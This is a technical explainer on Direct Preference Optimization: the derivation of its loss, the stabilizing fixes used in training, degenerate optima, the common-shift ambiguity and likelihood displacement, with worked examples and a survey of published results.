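# Stabilizing fixes in preference optimization and what they hide about the objective

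## Preference losses and the fixes added to them

Preference optimization methods train a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one marked better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers use it to make models more helpful and to teach them which requests to refuse.

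The DPO loss follows from a stated objective in a few lines of algebra. Training runs usually add fixes that do not follow from that objective, such as a cap on the size of each update, a softened label, a reference model that changes during training, or an extra supervised term. Some of these fixes change which model minimizes the loss, while others leave the minimum in place but keep training from reaching it. Telling them apart requires writing out the loss, starting with how a language model scores a whole response.

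### Log-probabilities, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

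The policy $\pi$ is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. Training code uses the logarithm of a response's probability, which turns the product of its token probabilities into a sum. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69, and one of 200 such tokens has about −139. Two responses can therefore differ in log-probability simply because they differ in length. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of a 4-billion-parameter model, divides log-probability by length for this reason. Of its 647 preference pairs, 447 concerned style, and the model could have distinguished the responses in those pairs by length.

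A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives the simple example of the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" preferred and "green" dispreferred. Rafailov and colleagues worked largely with human labels, but Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that a strong model now labels most DPO data.

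A pair records an order and nothing about how much better one response is. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal from statistics, supplies the missing link. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

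Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. No finite gap gives 100%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances.

The model is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also disagree, and a single reward function cannot represent this disagreement.

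### The objective: reward minus a penalty for drift

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a reward model to the pairs and then trained the policy to earn high reward from it, with a penalty for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

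Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

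Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from that data will produce responses the reward model overrates. Second, the penalty preserves variety, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation begins by solving this objective exactly. Writing the KL term out and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of

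$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It does not sum to one, so one divides it by its own total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. That changes the expression only by $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence, whose minimum is zero, and it reaches zero only where the two distributions are identical. So the optimal policy is

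$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results. With beta at 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its factor is about 2.7 times as large. Rescaling requires $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could write, which nobody can compute in practice.

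The next step avoids it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which depends only on two easily calculated log-probabilities. The second term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only reward differences.

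What is left is an ordinary classification problem. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and define the margin as the policy's log-probability change from the reference on the preferred response, minus the same change on the dispreferred one:

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

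The training loss averages this over all pairs. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training doesn't require fitting a reward model or generating text. In Lambert's lecture, the loss takes four lines of code.

In theory, the change of variables loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function, up to a shift per prompt, corresponds to exactly one policy in this form, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. But the equivalence concerns the optimum under the true preference probabilities. The original objective penalizes drift from the reference model on any response the policy might generate, whereas the DPO loss contains only the two responses in each pair and has no KL term. Raheja and Pochhi note that the constraint holds at the optimal solution but not during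 optimization.

On a finite set of pairs, the loss can have a degenerate optimum, a policy that minimizes it but is plainly not what the designer wanted. And because an equal change in both responses' log-probabilities doesn't change the margin, the preferred response can lose probability while the loss improves.

### What the gradient does

Differentiating the loss shows how hard training pushes on each pair:

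$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ sets the weight of each pair. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, the weight starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.027 at a margin of 10 and 0.0007 at a margin of 50. It approaches 0.1 when the policy strongly favors the dispreferred response. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the policy orders incorrectly and eases off on those it orders correctly, though the weight never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate, so the fading weight helped prevent degeneration from the beginning.

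Beta appears twice in the weight, and the two appearances pull against each other. On the usual reading, which Lambert also gives, a small beta frees the policy to move far from the reference model. That is correct as a description of the objective. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it can fail as a description of training, because the beta in front also shrinks every step. Suppose that updates on a pair become negligible once the weight falls below some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for noise, a decaying learning rate and a finite run. Training then stops at the margin

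$$m_{\mathrm{stop}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If $\beta$ is at most $2\tau$, the policy never leaves its starting point. Above $2\tau$, the stopping margin rises to a peak near $\beta=4.6\,\tau$ and then declines. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate and found the same rise and fall in the final KL divergence, which was almost zero at the smallest values of $\beta$, 0.83 per token at 0.002, and 0.54 at 0.01.

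These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. With the adaptive optimizers that most developers use, the effect shows up only at very small beta, and retuning the learning rate can offset some of it. Still, the result shows that training with plain DPO always stops short of the loss's minimum. The loss curve is a poor guide to how far short it stops, since Kruzhilov reports runs with nearly identical curves whose KL divergences differ several-fold.

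### Four places to intervene

A stabilizing fix is a change to the loss, the reference model or the training procedure that is meant to keep training usable but is not derived from the stated objective. The fixes can be grouped by which of these three they change.

- Fixes on the target margin, such as label smoothing or the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), make the loss stop pushing the two responses apart at a finite margin, where plain DPO never stops.
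- Fixes on the size and number of updates, such as gradient clipping, a low learning rate or early stopping, limit how far the model's weights travel.
- Fixes on the reference model move it along with the policy during training, or remove it from the loss.
- Fixes on the preferred response's absolute probability add a term, most often the SFT loss, that improves only when that response becomes more probable.

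All four are ordinary settings in Hugging Face's implementation.

| Where the fix acts | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin | IPO or hinge loss in place of the logistic one | Off |
| Updates | Cap on the gradient's norm; learning rate; passes over the data | 1.0; 0.000001; 3 |
| Reference model | Periodic blending of the policy into the reference | Off; if on, every 512 steps, with 60% weight on the policy |
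| Preferred response's probability | SFT loss added with a chosen weight | Off |

In the second row, gradient clipping is on unless the user turns it off, and the learning rate is one fiftieth of the default in the library's general-purpose trainer, so a "plain DPO" run with these defaults already includes stabilizing fixes.

Released models also use these fixes. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of small open-weight models, describes an online form of DPO in which the policy generates both responses and a reward model compares them. The developers replaced the hard label with the reward model's probability that each response is the better one. They also adjusted the reward model's temperature, which controls how close its probabilities are to 0 or 1, and rescaled the loss to make it less dependent on beta, both "to stabilize the learning process."

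Changing the temperature $\beta$ and multiplying the loss by a constant can be quite different interventions, even when they are described the same way. If the reward model gives a response a 90% chance of being better, the loss on that pair is lowest where $\beta m$ equals log 9, about 2.2, so changing $\beta$ changes the margin $m$ at which the loss is lowest. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves that margin the same and changes only the size of the training steps.

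The question for every fix in the list is whether it changes which policy minimizes the loss or only how close training gets to that policy. If the fix changes the minimizer, the designer has a new objective and can examine it. If it only affects how close training gets, the old minimum is still there, and a longer run, a higher learning rate or a different optimizer may bring the policy nearer to it.

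### Why the answer bears on safety

DPO is no longer at the center of every training recipe. Lambert judges that it produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models. DPO remains common in open models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) place it between SFT and reinforcement learning and report gains at each stage.

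Preference training is used partly to teach refusal, and the results depend on details that the loss does not show. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used DPO to train a small chat model, comparable to models of 2023 and 2024, on writing, instruction following and safety. When humans wrote the preferred refusals, the model learned to refuse too much and lost earlier abilities. Using refusals that the model itself had generated under a special prompt avoided both problems. The human-written refusals were very improbable under the initial policy, so training had to change the policy a lot to make them likely.

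Refusal can also decline when training doesn't target it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports this effect after DPO on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots on everyday requests. Refusals across three benchmarks of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points in one version of the model and by 6.8 points in a version trained on safety data late in pretraining.

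*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to teach refusal with DPO. In one of them, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, and the logged margin looked excellent. But the model refused none of the 16 harmful requests it was then asked to respond to freely, which it had not seen in training.

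## What minimizing the loss allows

DPO training can widen the margin on almost every pair and still leave a model that responds badly, because the loss depends on the policy only through the margin. This allows two separate flaws. The first is the unbounded margin. When one response always wins in the data, no finite margin minimizes the loss, so training keeps widening the margin. The second is the common shift, an equal change in the log-probabilities of both responses, which changes neither the margin nor the loss. A fix for one flaw may not fix the other.

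### The unbounded margin

Suppose that annotators compare the same two responses many times and choose $y_w$ with probability $p$. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

It is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m)=p$, which means at the margin

$$m^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is 0.8 and beta is 0.1, this margin is about 13.9, and doubling beta halves it. As $p$ approaches 1, the logarithm grows without limit, and at $p=1$ no finite margin is optimal.

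Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model. If one response always beats another, the model requires an infinite gap between their rewards. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of beta. The KL penalty therefore has less and less effect as preferences become more certain.

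Small samples of annotators are often unanimous even when people in general are not. Azar and colleagues use the example of a true preference of 0.8, where 80% of people prefer one response to the other. Three annotators would all choose that response about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51), and the data would then show a preference of 1. With a single annotator, the observed preference is always 0 or 1. One time in five, the label favors the other response, and the loss is then lowest when the policy never gives the response that most people prefer.

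Azar and colleagues also show why the objective itself puts so much weight on near-certainty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both RLHF and DPO maximize the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 91% adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, as does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, although few designers would value the two improvements equally.

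They checked the argument on a toy problem with three responses, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *a* beats *c*. The policy had one free parameter per response, and training ran for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds at each setting of beta. Plain DPO drove the probability of *a* to 1 at every setting. The opposite effect, in which the probability of a response that never wins goes to zero, should be more common in real data, because half of the responses in a dataset never win if each appears only once.

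Contradictions in the data can restore a finite minimum. If *c* had beaten *a* in this toy problem, the preferences would have formed a cycle. The three margins around the cycle must sum to zero, so the loss is lowest when all three are zero. Preference datasets seldom contain such contradictions, because they seldom compare the same response twice.

The loss has no minimum when one response always wins. With beta at 1, the loss is 0.095 at a margin of 2.3, 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, but it is above zero at every finite margin. A language model with finite weights also gives every response some probability, so training can approach but never reach a policy that gives the losing response none. Calling such a policy "optimal" means only that the loss approaches zero as training approaches that policy.

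### Why a reward model gives some protection

Ordinary RLHF starts with the same labels and Bradley-Terry loss, so its optimal rewards are also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that it is still more robust in practice because the reward model underfits. Developers regularize the reward model, so the reward gap it assigns to a pair stays finite, and the KL penalty can balance the reward during reinforcement learning.

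Suppose reward-model training ends with the preferred response scoring 3 points above the other, which corresponds to a 95% chance that it wins the comparison. With beta at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by $e^3$, or about 20. With beta at 3, it multiplies them by only 2.7. DPO has no separate stage in which the score gap stops growing before beta takes effect. Its policy is also its reward model, so fitting the labels more closely moves the policy further from the reference.

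This protection comes from imperfect fitting. A reward model that fitted the same labels perfectly would have the same infinite gap, and the KL penalty would be just as ineffective. IPO, the remedy Azar and colleagues propose, instead gives the loss a finite target margin.

Beta can affect where training stops without affecting where the minimum lies, so this account of beta is compatible with some evidence that seems to conflict with it. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, trained Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, with DPO at several values of beta and estimated the final KL divergence from 32 sampled responses per prompt. Larger values of beta left the policy closer to the reference model. Kruzhilov's formula for the stopping margin gives the same pattern once beta is past its peak. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*,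 make a similar point, that beta can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change that solution.

### Optimal policies that abandon the training data

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy can have an infinite margin without always giving the preferred response, which makes an infinite margin more worrying. They assume that no response appears twice in the set of pairs and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They leave out the prompt for simplicity, but the same reasoning applies to each prompt separately.

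By their Proposition 1, every optimal policy has an infinite margin on every pair, for any positive beta. No two pairs share a response, so training can change one pair's margin without affecting any other and can minimize each pair's loss separately. Each loss approaches zero only as that pair's margin goes to infinity.

Corollary 1 states this in terms of probabilities. The reference model gives each response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so an infinite margin requires the ratio $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ to be infinite. This happens when the dispreferred response has zero probability and the preferred response has positive probability. Conversely, every policy that gives zero probability to all dispreferred responses and positive probability to each preferred one is optimal.

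The condition doesn't require the preferred probabilities to be large. With 1,000 pairs, a policy can satisfy it while giving each preferred response one chance in a billion, never producing a dispreferred response, and putting the remaining 99.9999% of its probability on a line of commas. A policy that divides all its probability among the 1,000 preferred responses also satisfies it. Because the minimum is a limit, the preferred probabilities can even shrink toward zero, provided that the dispreferred ones shrink faster.

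Fisch and colleagues describe this as an unusual kind of overfitting. An overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too often, but here it might almost never produce anything like the good examples. They consider their assumptions fairly realistic because typical datasets have one or a few labels per comparison and the policy has billions of parameters.

The result shows that the loss permits the line of commas, not that training will lead to it over the preferred responses. Establishing that would require knowing how training moves through the set of optimal policies.

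### One equation for two probabilities

The corollary combines both flaws, because it has infinite margins as well as freedom in the preferred probabilities. Asadi and colleagues isolate the common shift by considering a finite margin. Suppose that the training label is soft, so that it gives the preferred response a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ of being better, and not 1. The loss on the pair is then lowest when

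$$\pi(y_w\mid x)=\eta\,\pi(y_l\mid x),\qquad \eta=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. On a graph with the two probabilities as axes, its solutions form a straight line from the origin, where both probabilities are zero, to the point where they add up to 1. Every point on the line between these ends has the same loss.

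Limiting the margin therefore does not prevent the common shift. Asadi and colleagues' argument covers IPO, DPO with softened labels, and plain DPO in the limit where $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Azar and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for IPO in an appendix. If the model can give three responses but the data compare only two of them, infinitely many policies minimize the loss. To prove that the minimum is unique, Azar and colleagues have to assume that the comparisons cover every response the reference model could give.

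That assumption explains why the original derivation of DPO seemed to have no such gap. If annotators compared all possible responses, the data would fix the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses. Since the probabilities must also sum to 1, these ratios would determine the whole policy. When a prompt has only a single pair, the data fix one ratio and leave the rest of the distribution undetermined.

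The loss also fails to determine which objective it came from. Asadi and colleagues replace the KL penalty, which covers every response, with a penalty on only the set $S$ of responses that appear in the data for a prompt:

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Let $\lambda$ be the Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero for a response in $S$ gives

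$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda)/\beta-1}$$

The multiplier is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the margin, as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. The result is again the DPO loss. The two objectives have different optimal policies, but the log-probabilities those policies assign to the two responses differ only by a common shift.

The shift can be large. Under the altered objective, $\lambda$ is at least as high as the reward of the best response outside the data. If a response in the data has a reward no higher than that best response's, the exponent is at most −1, so the optimal policy cuts its probability to 37% of the reference value or less. This applies to both preferred and dispreferred responses. The condition is easy to meet, because the data contain only two responses to a typical prompt, and the best of all other possible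 responses probably has at least as high a reward.

None of this proves that DPO is really solving the altered objective, only that its loss is equally consistent with either one.

### Two policies with the same loss

A small example, adapted from Asadi and colleagues, illustrates the common shift. Beta is 1, and the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02, the dispreferred one 0.01, and all other responses combined 0.97.

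| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Everything else | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.58 | ln 10 ≈ 2.303 | 0.095 |
| Policy B | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.99895 | ln 10 ≈ 2.303 | 0.095 |

Policy A multiplies the preferred probability by 20 and the dispreferred one by 2. Policy B divides them by 20 and by 200. In both cases the preferred response gains a factor of 10 relative to the other, so the margin is the natural logarithm of 10. One can get from A to B by dividing both probabilities by 400, a common shift of about −6 in log-probability. (Asadi and colleagues print 0.0002 for the dispreferred probability in B, but their own equation requires 0.00005.)

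If the label gives the preferred response a 10 in 11 chance of being better, policies A and B both minimize the loss exactly. With a hard label, both can still lower the loss. Halving the dispreferred response's probability lowers the loss by the same amount for both policies and brings B no closer to A.

Either policy could be optimal under the original objective, even though A looks like what the designer wanted and B has made the preferred response 20 times rarer. If we treat all other responses as a single response and solve the optimal-policy formula for its reward, A is optimal when that reward is about 3.5 below the preferred response's, and B is optimal when it is about 3.0 above. The preference pair doesn't show which is true. An explicit reward model would have to estimate the reward of other responses, and the reinforcement learning stage would use that estimate, but the DPO loss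 doesn't contain one.

Measuring KL divergence would not necessarily identify B as the worse policy either. If all the other responses keep their relative proportions, the divergence from the reference model is 0.91 for A and only 0.03 for B. But it would be large for B if the extra probability went to a few strings that the reference model almost never generates.

Choosing between A and B requires a second condition on the probabilities. Asadi and colleagues' method adds one that limits how far the pair's combined probability can move.

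### Whether real networks rule these policies out

These arguments rely on training being able to set each of the policy's probabilities separately. But a real network computes them all from shared weights, so making one sentence more likely usually makes similar sentences more likely too. This might prevent a policy like B.

Fisch and colleagues examine a very simple model with shared parameters, a bag-of-words model. Each word $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the probability of a response depends only on how often each word occurs in it. For a response of $n$ words with word counts $c(y)$,

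$$\log\pi_\theta(y)=c(y)\cdot\theta-n\log\sum_i e^{\theta_i}$$

They train it with DPO on a single pair of equally long responses, starting with every score at zero. The last term cancels from the margin, so every gradient step moves the scores in the direction $\Delta=c(y_w)-c(y_l)$, the difference in word counts. The scores of words that occur equally often in both responses don't change.

In a small example, the vocabulary has four words and "tea is hot" is preferred to "tea is cold". Training raises the score of "hot" and lowers the score of "cold" by the same amount. With beta at 1, the probabilities change as follows:

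| Margin | DPO loss | "tea is hot" | "tea is cold" | "hot hot hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1.4 | 0.22 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.004% | below 0.000001% | 96% |

The probability of the preferred response rises slightly and then falls almost to zero, while the loss decreases throughout. The probability falls because the preferred response contains "tea", "is" and "hot", and the first two become less likely as "hot" gains most of the probability.

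Fisch and colleagues' Propositions 2 and 3 generalize this. Proposition 2 replaces the logarithm of the sum with the largest score, which gives an upper bound on the preferred response's probability. Each training step changes the logarithm of this bound by a positive multiple of

$$\sum_j c_j(y_w)\big(\Delta_j-\max_i\Delta_i\big)$$

No term in this sum can be positive, so the bound never rises. It falls unless the preferred response consists entirely of words with the largest difference in counts. The proposition applies only to the bound, so the probability itself can rise at first, as in the tea example.

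Proposition 3 identifies where the probability goes. Let $\hat y$ be a response that repeats the word with the largest difference in counts. The log-probability of the preferred response minus that of $\hat y$ is zero at the start and then changes in proportion to

$$k=c(y_w)\cdot\Delta-n\max_i\Delta_i\le 0$$

In the tea example, $k$ is −2. If two 100-word responses differ in only one word, and neither version of that word appears elsewhere in either response, $k$ is −99. Near-identical pairs therefore degrade fastest, so a stopping point that suits very different responses may come too late for near-identical ones.

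This is a good answer to the claim that shared parameters must prevent degenerate optima. The loss permits both good and bad policies in a free table, but the restriction in the bag-of-words model steers gradient descent to a bad one. However, the model is much simpler than a modern network. It has no word order or context, and the propositions cover only a single pair and a uniform start. A model that reads context could raise the score of "hot" only after "tea is", and then the preferred response could approach a probability of 1. Shared parameters can therefore help or harm, and an analysis of optima alone cannot show which will happen. Asadi and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, since gradient descent generally finds only a local optimum.

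Measurements during training suggest that language models do shift probability away from both responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracks the logarithm of the two responses' combined probability and reports a gradual decline under DPO. The lost probability must have gone to responses outside the pair. These could include paraphrases of the preferred response, which would do no harm. The paper argues that similar responses probably lose probability too, but it measures only the two exact strings.

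Shared parameters can also create a bad minimum where the data would otherwise rule one out. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) assume unlimited comparisons with the true Bradley-Terry frequencies, so no preference looks certain just because the sample is small. A network with far fewer parameters than there are possible responses can express only some reward functions. If the true one is not among them, DPO finds the closest approximation, weighting the fit on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data. The policy that minimizes the loss then depends on which comparisons someone happened to collect.

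In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise the first only by lowering the second. It starts at $\theta=0$, with all three equally likely. Almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes the second response, the best one, less likely. With beta at 10, $\theta$ comes to about 0.1, the best response falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. Maximizing the true reward minus the KL penalty could not lower the average reward, even in the same restricted model, because staying at the reference policy incurs no penalty and already gives an average of 2. It would instead lower $\theta$ and make the best response more likely.

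## Why the preferred response can lose probability

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred response's probability while the preference loss improves. It happens during a particular training run, and developers can detect it by tracking the log-probabilities of the preferred responses. A degenerate optimum is a property of the loss and exists whether or not any run comes near it. Generation collapse appears in sampled text, for example as one word repeated for a whole page. Displacement can occur without collapse, for example when probability moves from a preferred response to good paraphrases of it.

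The harm depends on where the lost probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) calls displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning. The preference loss does not show which of the two has occurred.

### When a gradient step lowers the preferred response

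Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ on one pair then has these effects, where $c=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the pair's weight in the DPO gradient:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta c\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

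The squared terms are the direct effects of the update, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The inner product is the effect that each of these changes has on the other response through the shared weights. The preferred response loses probability when the inner product is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues named this coupling gradient entanglement in 2024.

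Suppose that $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and their inner product is 1.6. The preferred log-probability falls by 0.6 units and the dispreferred one by 2.4. Both responses lose probability, but the margin grows by 1.8. The margin's change is always proportional to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, so a small enough step never reduces it. The preferred response can lose probability only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$, since otherwise the inner product cannot exceed $\|g_w\|^2$.

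Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a theorem that describes training without this coupling. For a response $y$ that the data compare with a set $C$ of rivals, they define its actual share of wins and the share that the current policy implies:

$$\hat P_w(y)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}\mathbf 1\{y\succ y'\},\qquad \hat P_{w,\theta}(y)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}\sigma\big(\beta\,m(y,y')\big)$$

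A gradient step raises a response's probability if its actual share of wins is larger than the share the policy implies, and lowers it if the actual share is smaller. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons while the policy implies 75% should therefore become less likely, which is a harmless correction. But most preferred responses appear in only one pair, so their actual share of wins is 1. The implied share is always below 1, so the theorem predicts that every step makes these responses more likely.

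Training runs often contradict this prediction, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the gap to correlations between responses. Their formula for the size of the change contains only the response's own gradient, not its inner products with the gradients of other responses. In their experiments, one step on a single pair moved both responses as the theorem predicts, but it also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one, which the theorem does not predict. When they took one step on a whole set of pairs, many preferred responses became less likely.

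### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Displacement can occur with few pairs if training continues for more than one step. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model would make a given statement, with single-token answers. After briefly fine-tuning three models on such answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with beta at 0.1, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, to rule out unstable optimization as an explanation for the results.

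| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in preferred token's probability | Change from start to step 100 | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Not reported for most runs | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | Yes, Yeah |
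| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Not reported | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | Maybe, No, Never |

The third column gives the largest fall between any two steps, not the change over the whole run. In the first row, the probability of "Yes" started near 0.09, rose to 0.96 and then fell to 0.27. In four of the six rows, the preferred token was more likely at the end of training than at the start. The same paper's formal definition compares those two points, so these four rows would probably not qualify as displacement.

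The largest drop was benign because the model's answer still agreed with the statement. Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but nearly all of the lost probability went to "yes" and to the same word with a space in front.

The worst case was OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never". Within five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three largest gainers in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. By step 25, however, lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the main gainers. The reversal of meaning was brief, but stopping at step 5 would have preserved it. In the other two models, each token with a different meaning was a main gainer in only one or two runs.

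The results with IPO show that a finite target margin does not prevent displacement. Under IPO, OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and that of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 by step 25. In the other five settings, the falls ranged from 0.01 to 0.25, at a learning rate ten times lower than for DPO.

### The role of embeddings

These reversals follow from how a language model computes next-token probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$, the unembedding, and the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

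Razin and colleagues prove that if training changes only the unembeddings, a single preferred token cannot lose probability. The fall depends on changes in $h$. For single-token answers, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, so every other token's logit changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

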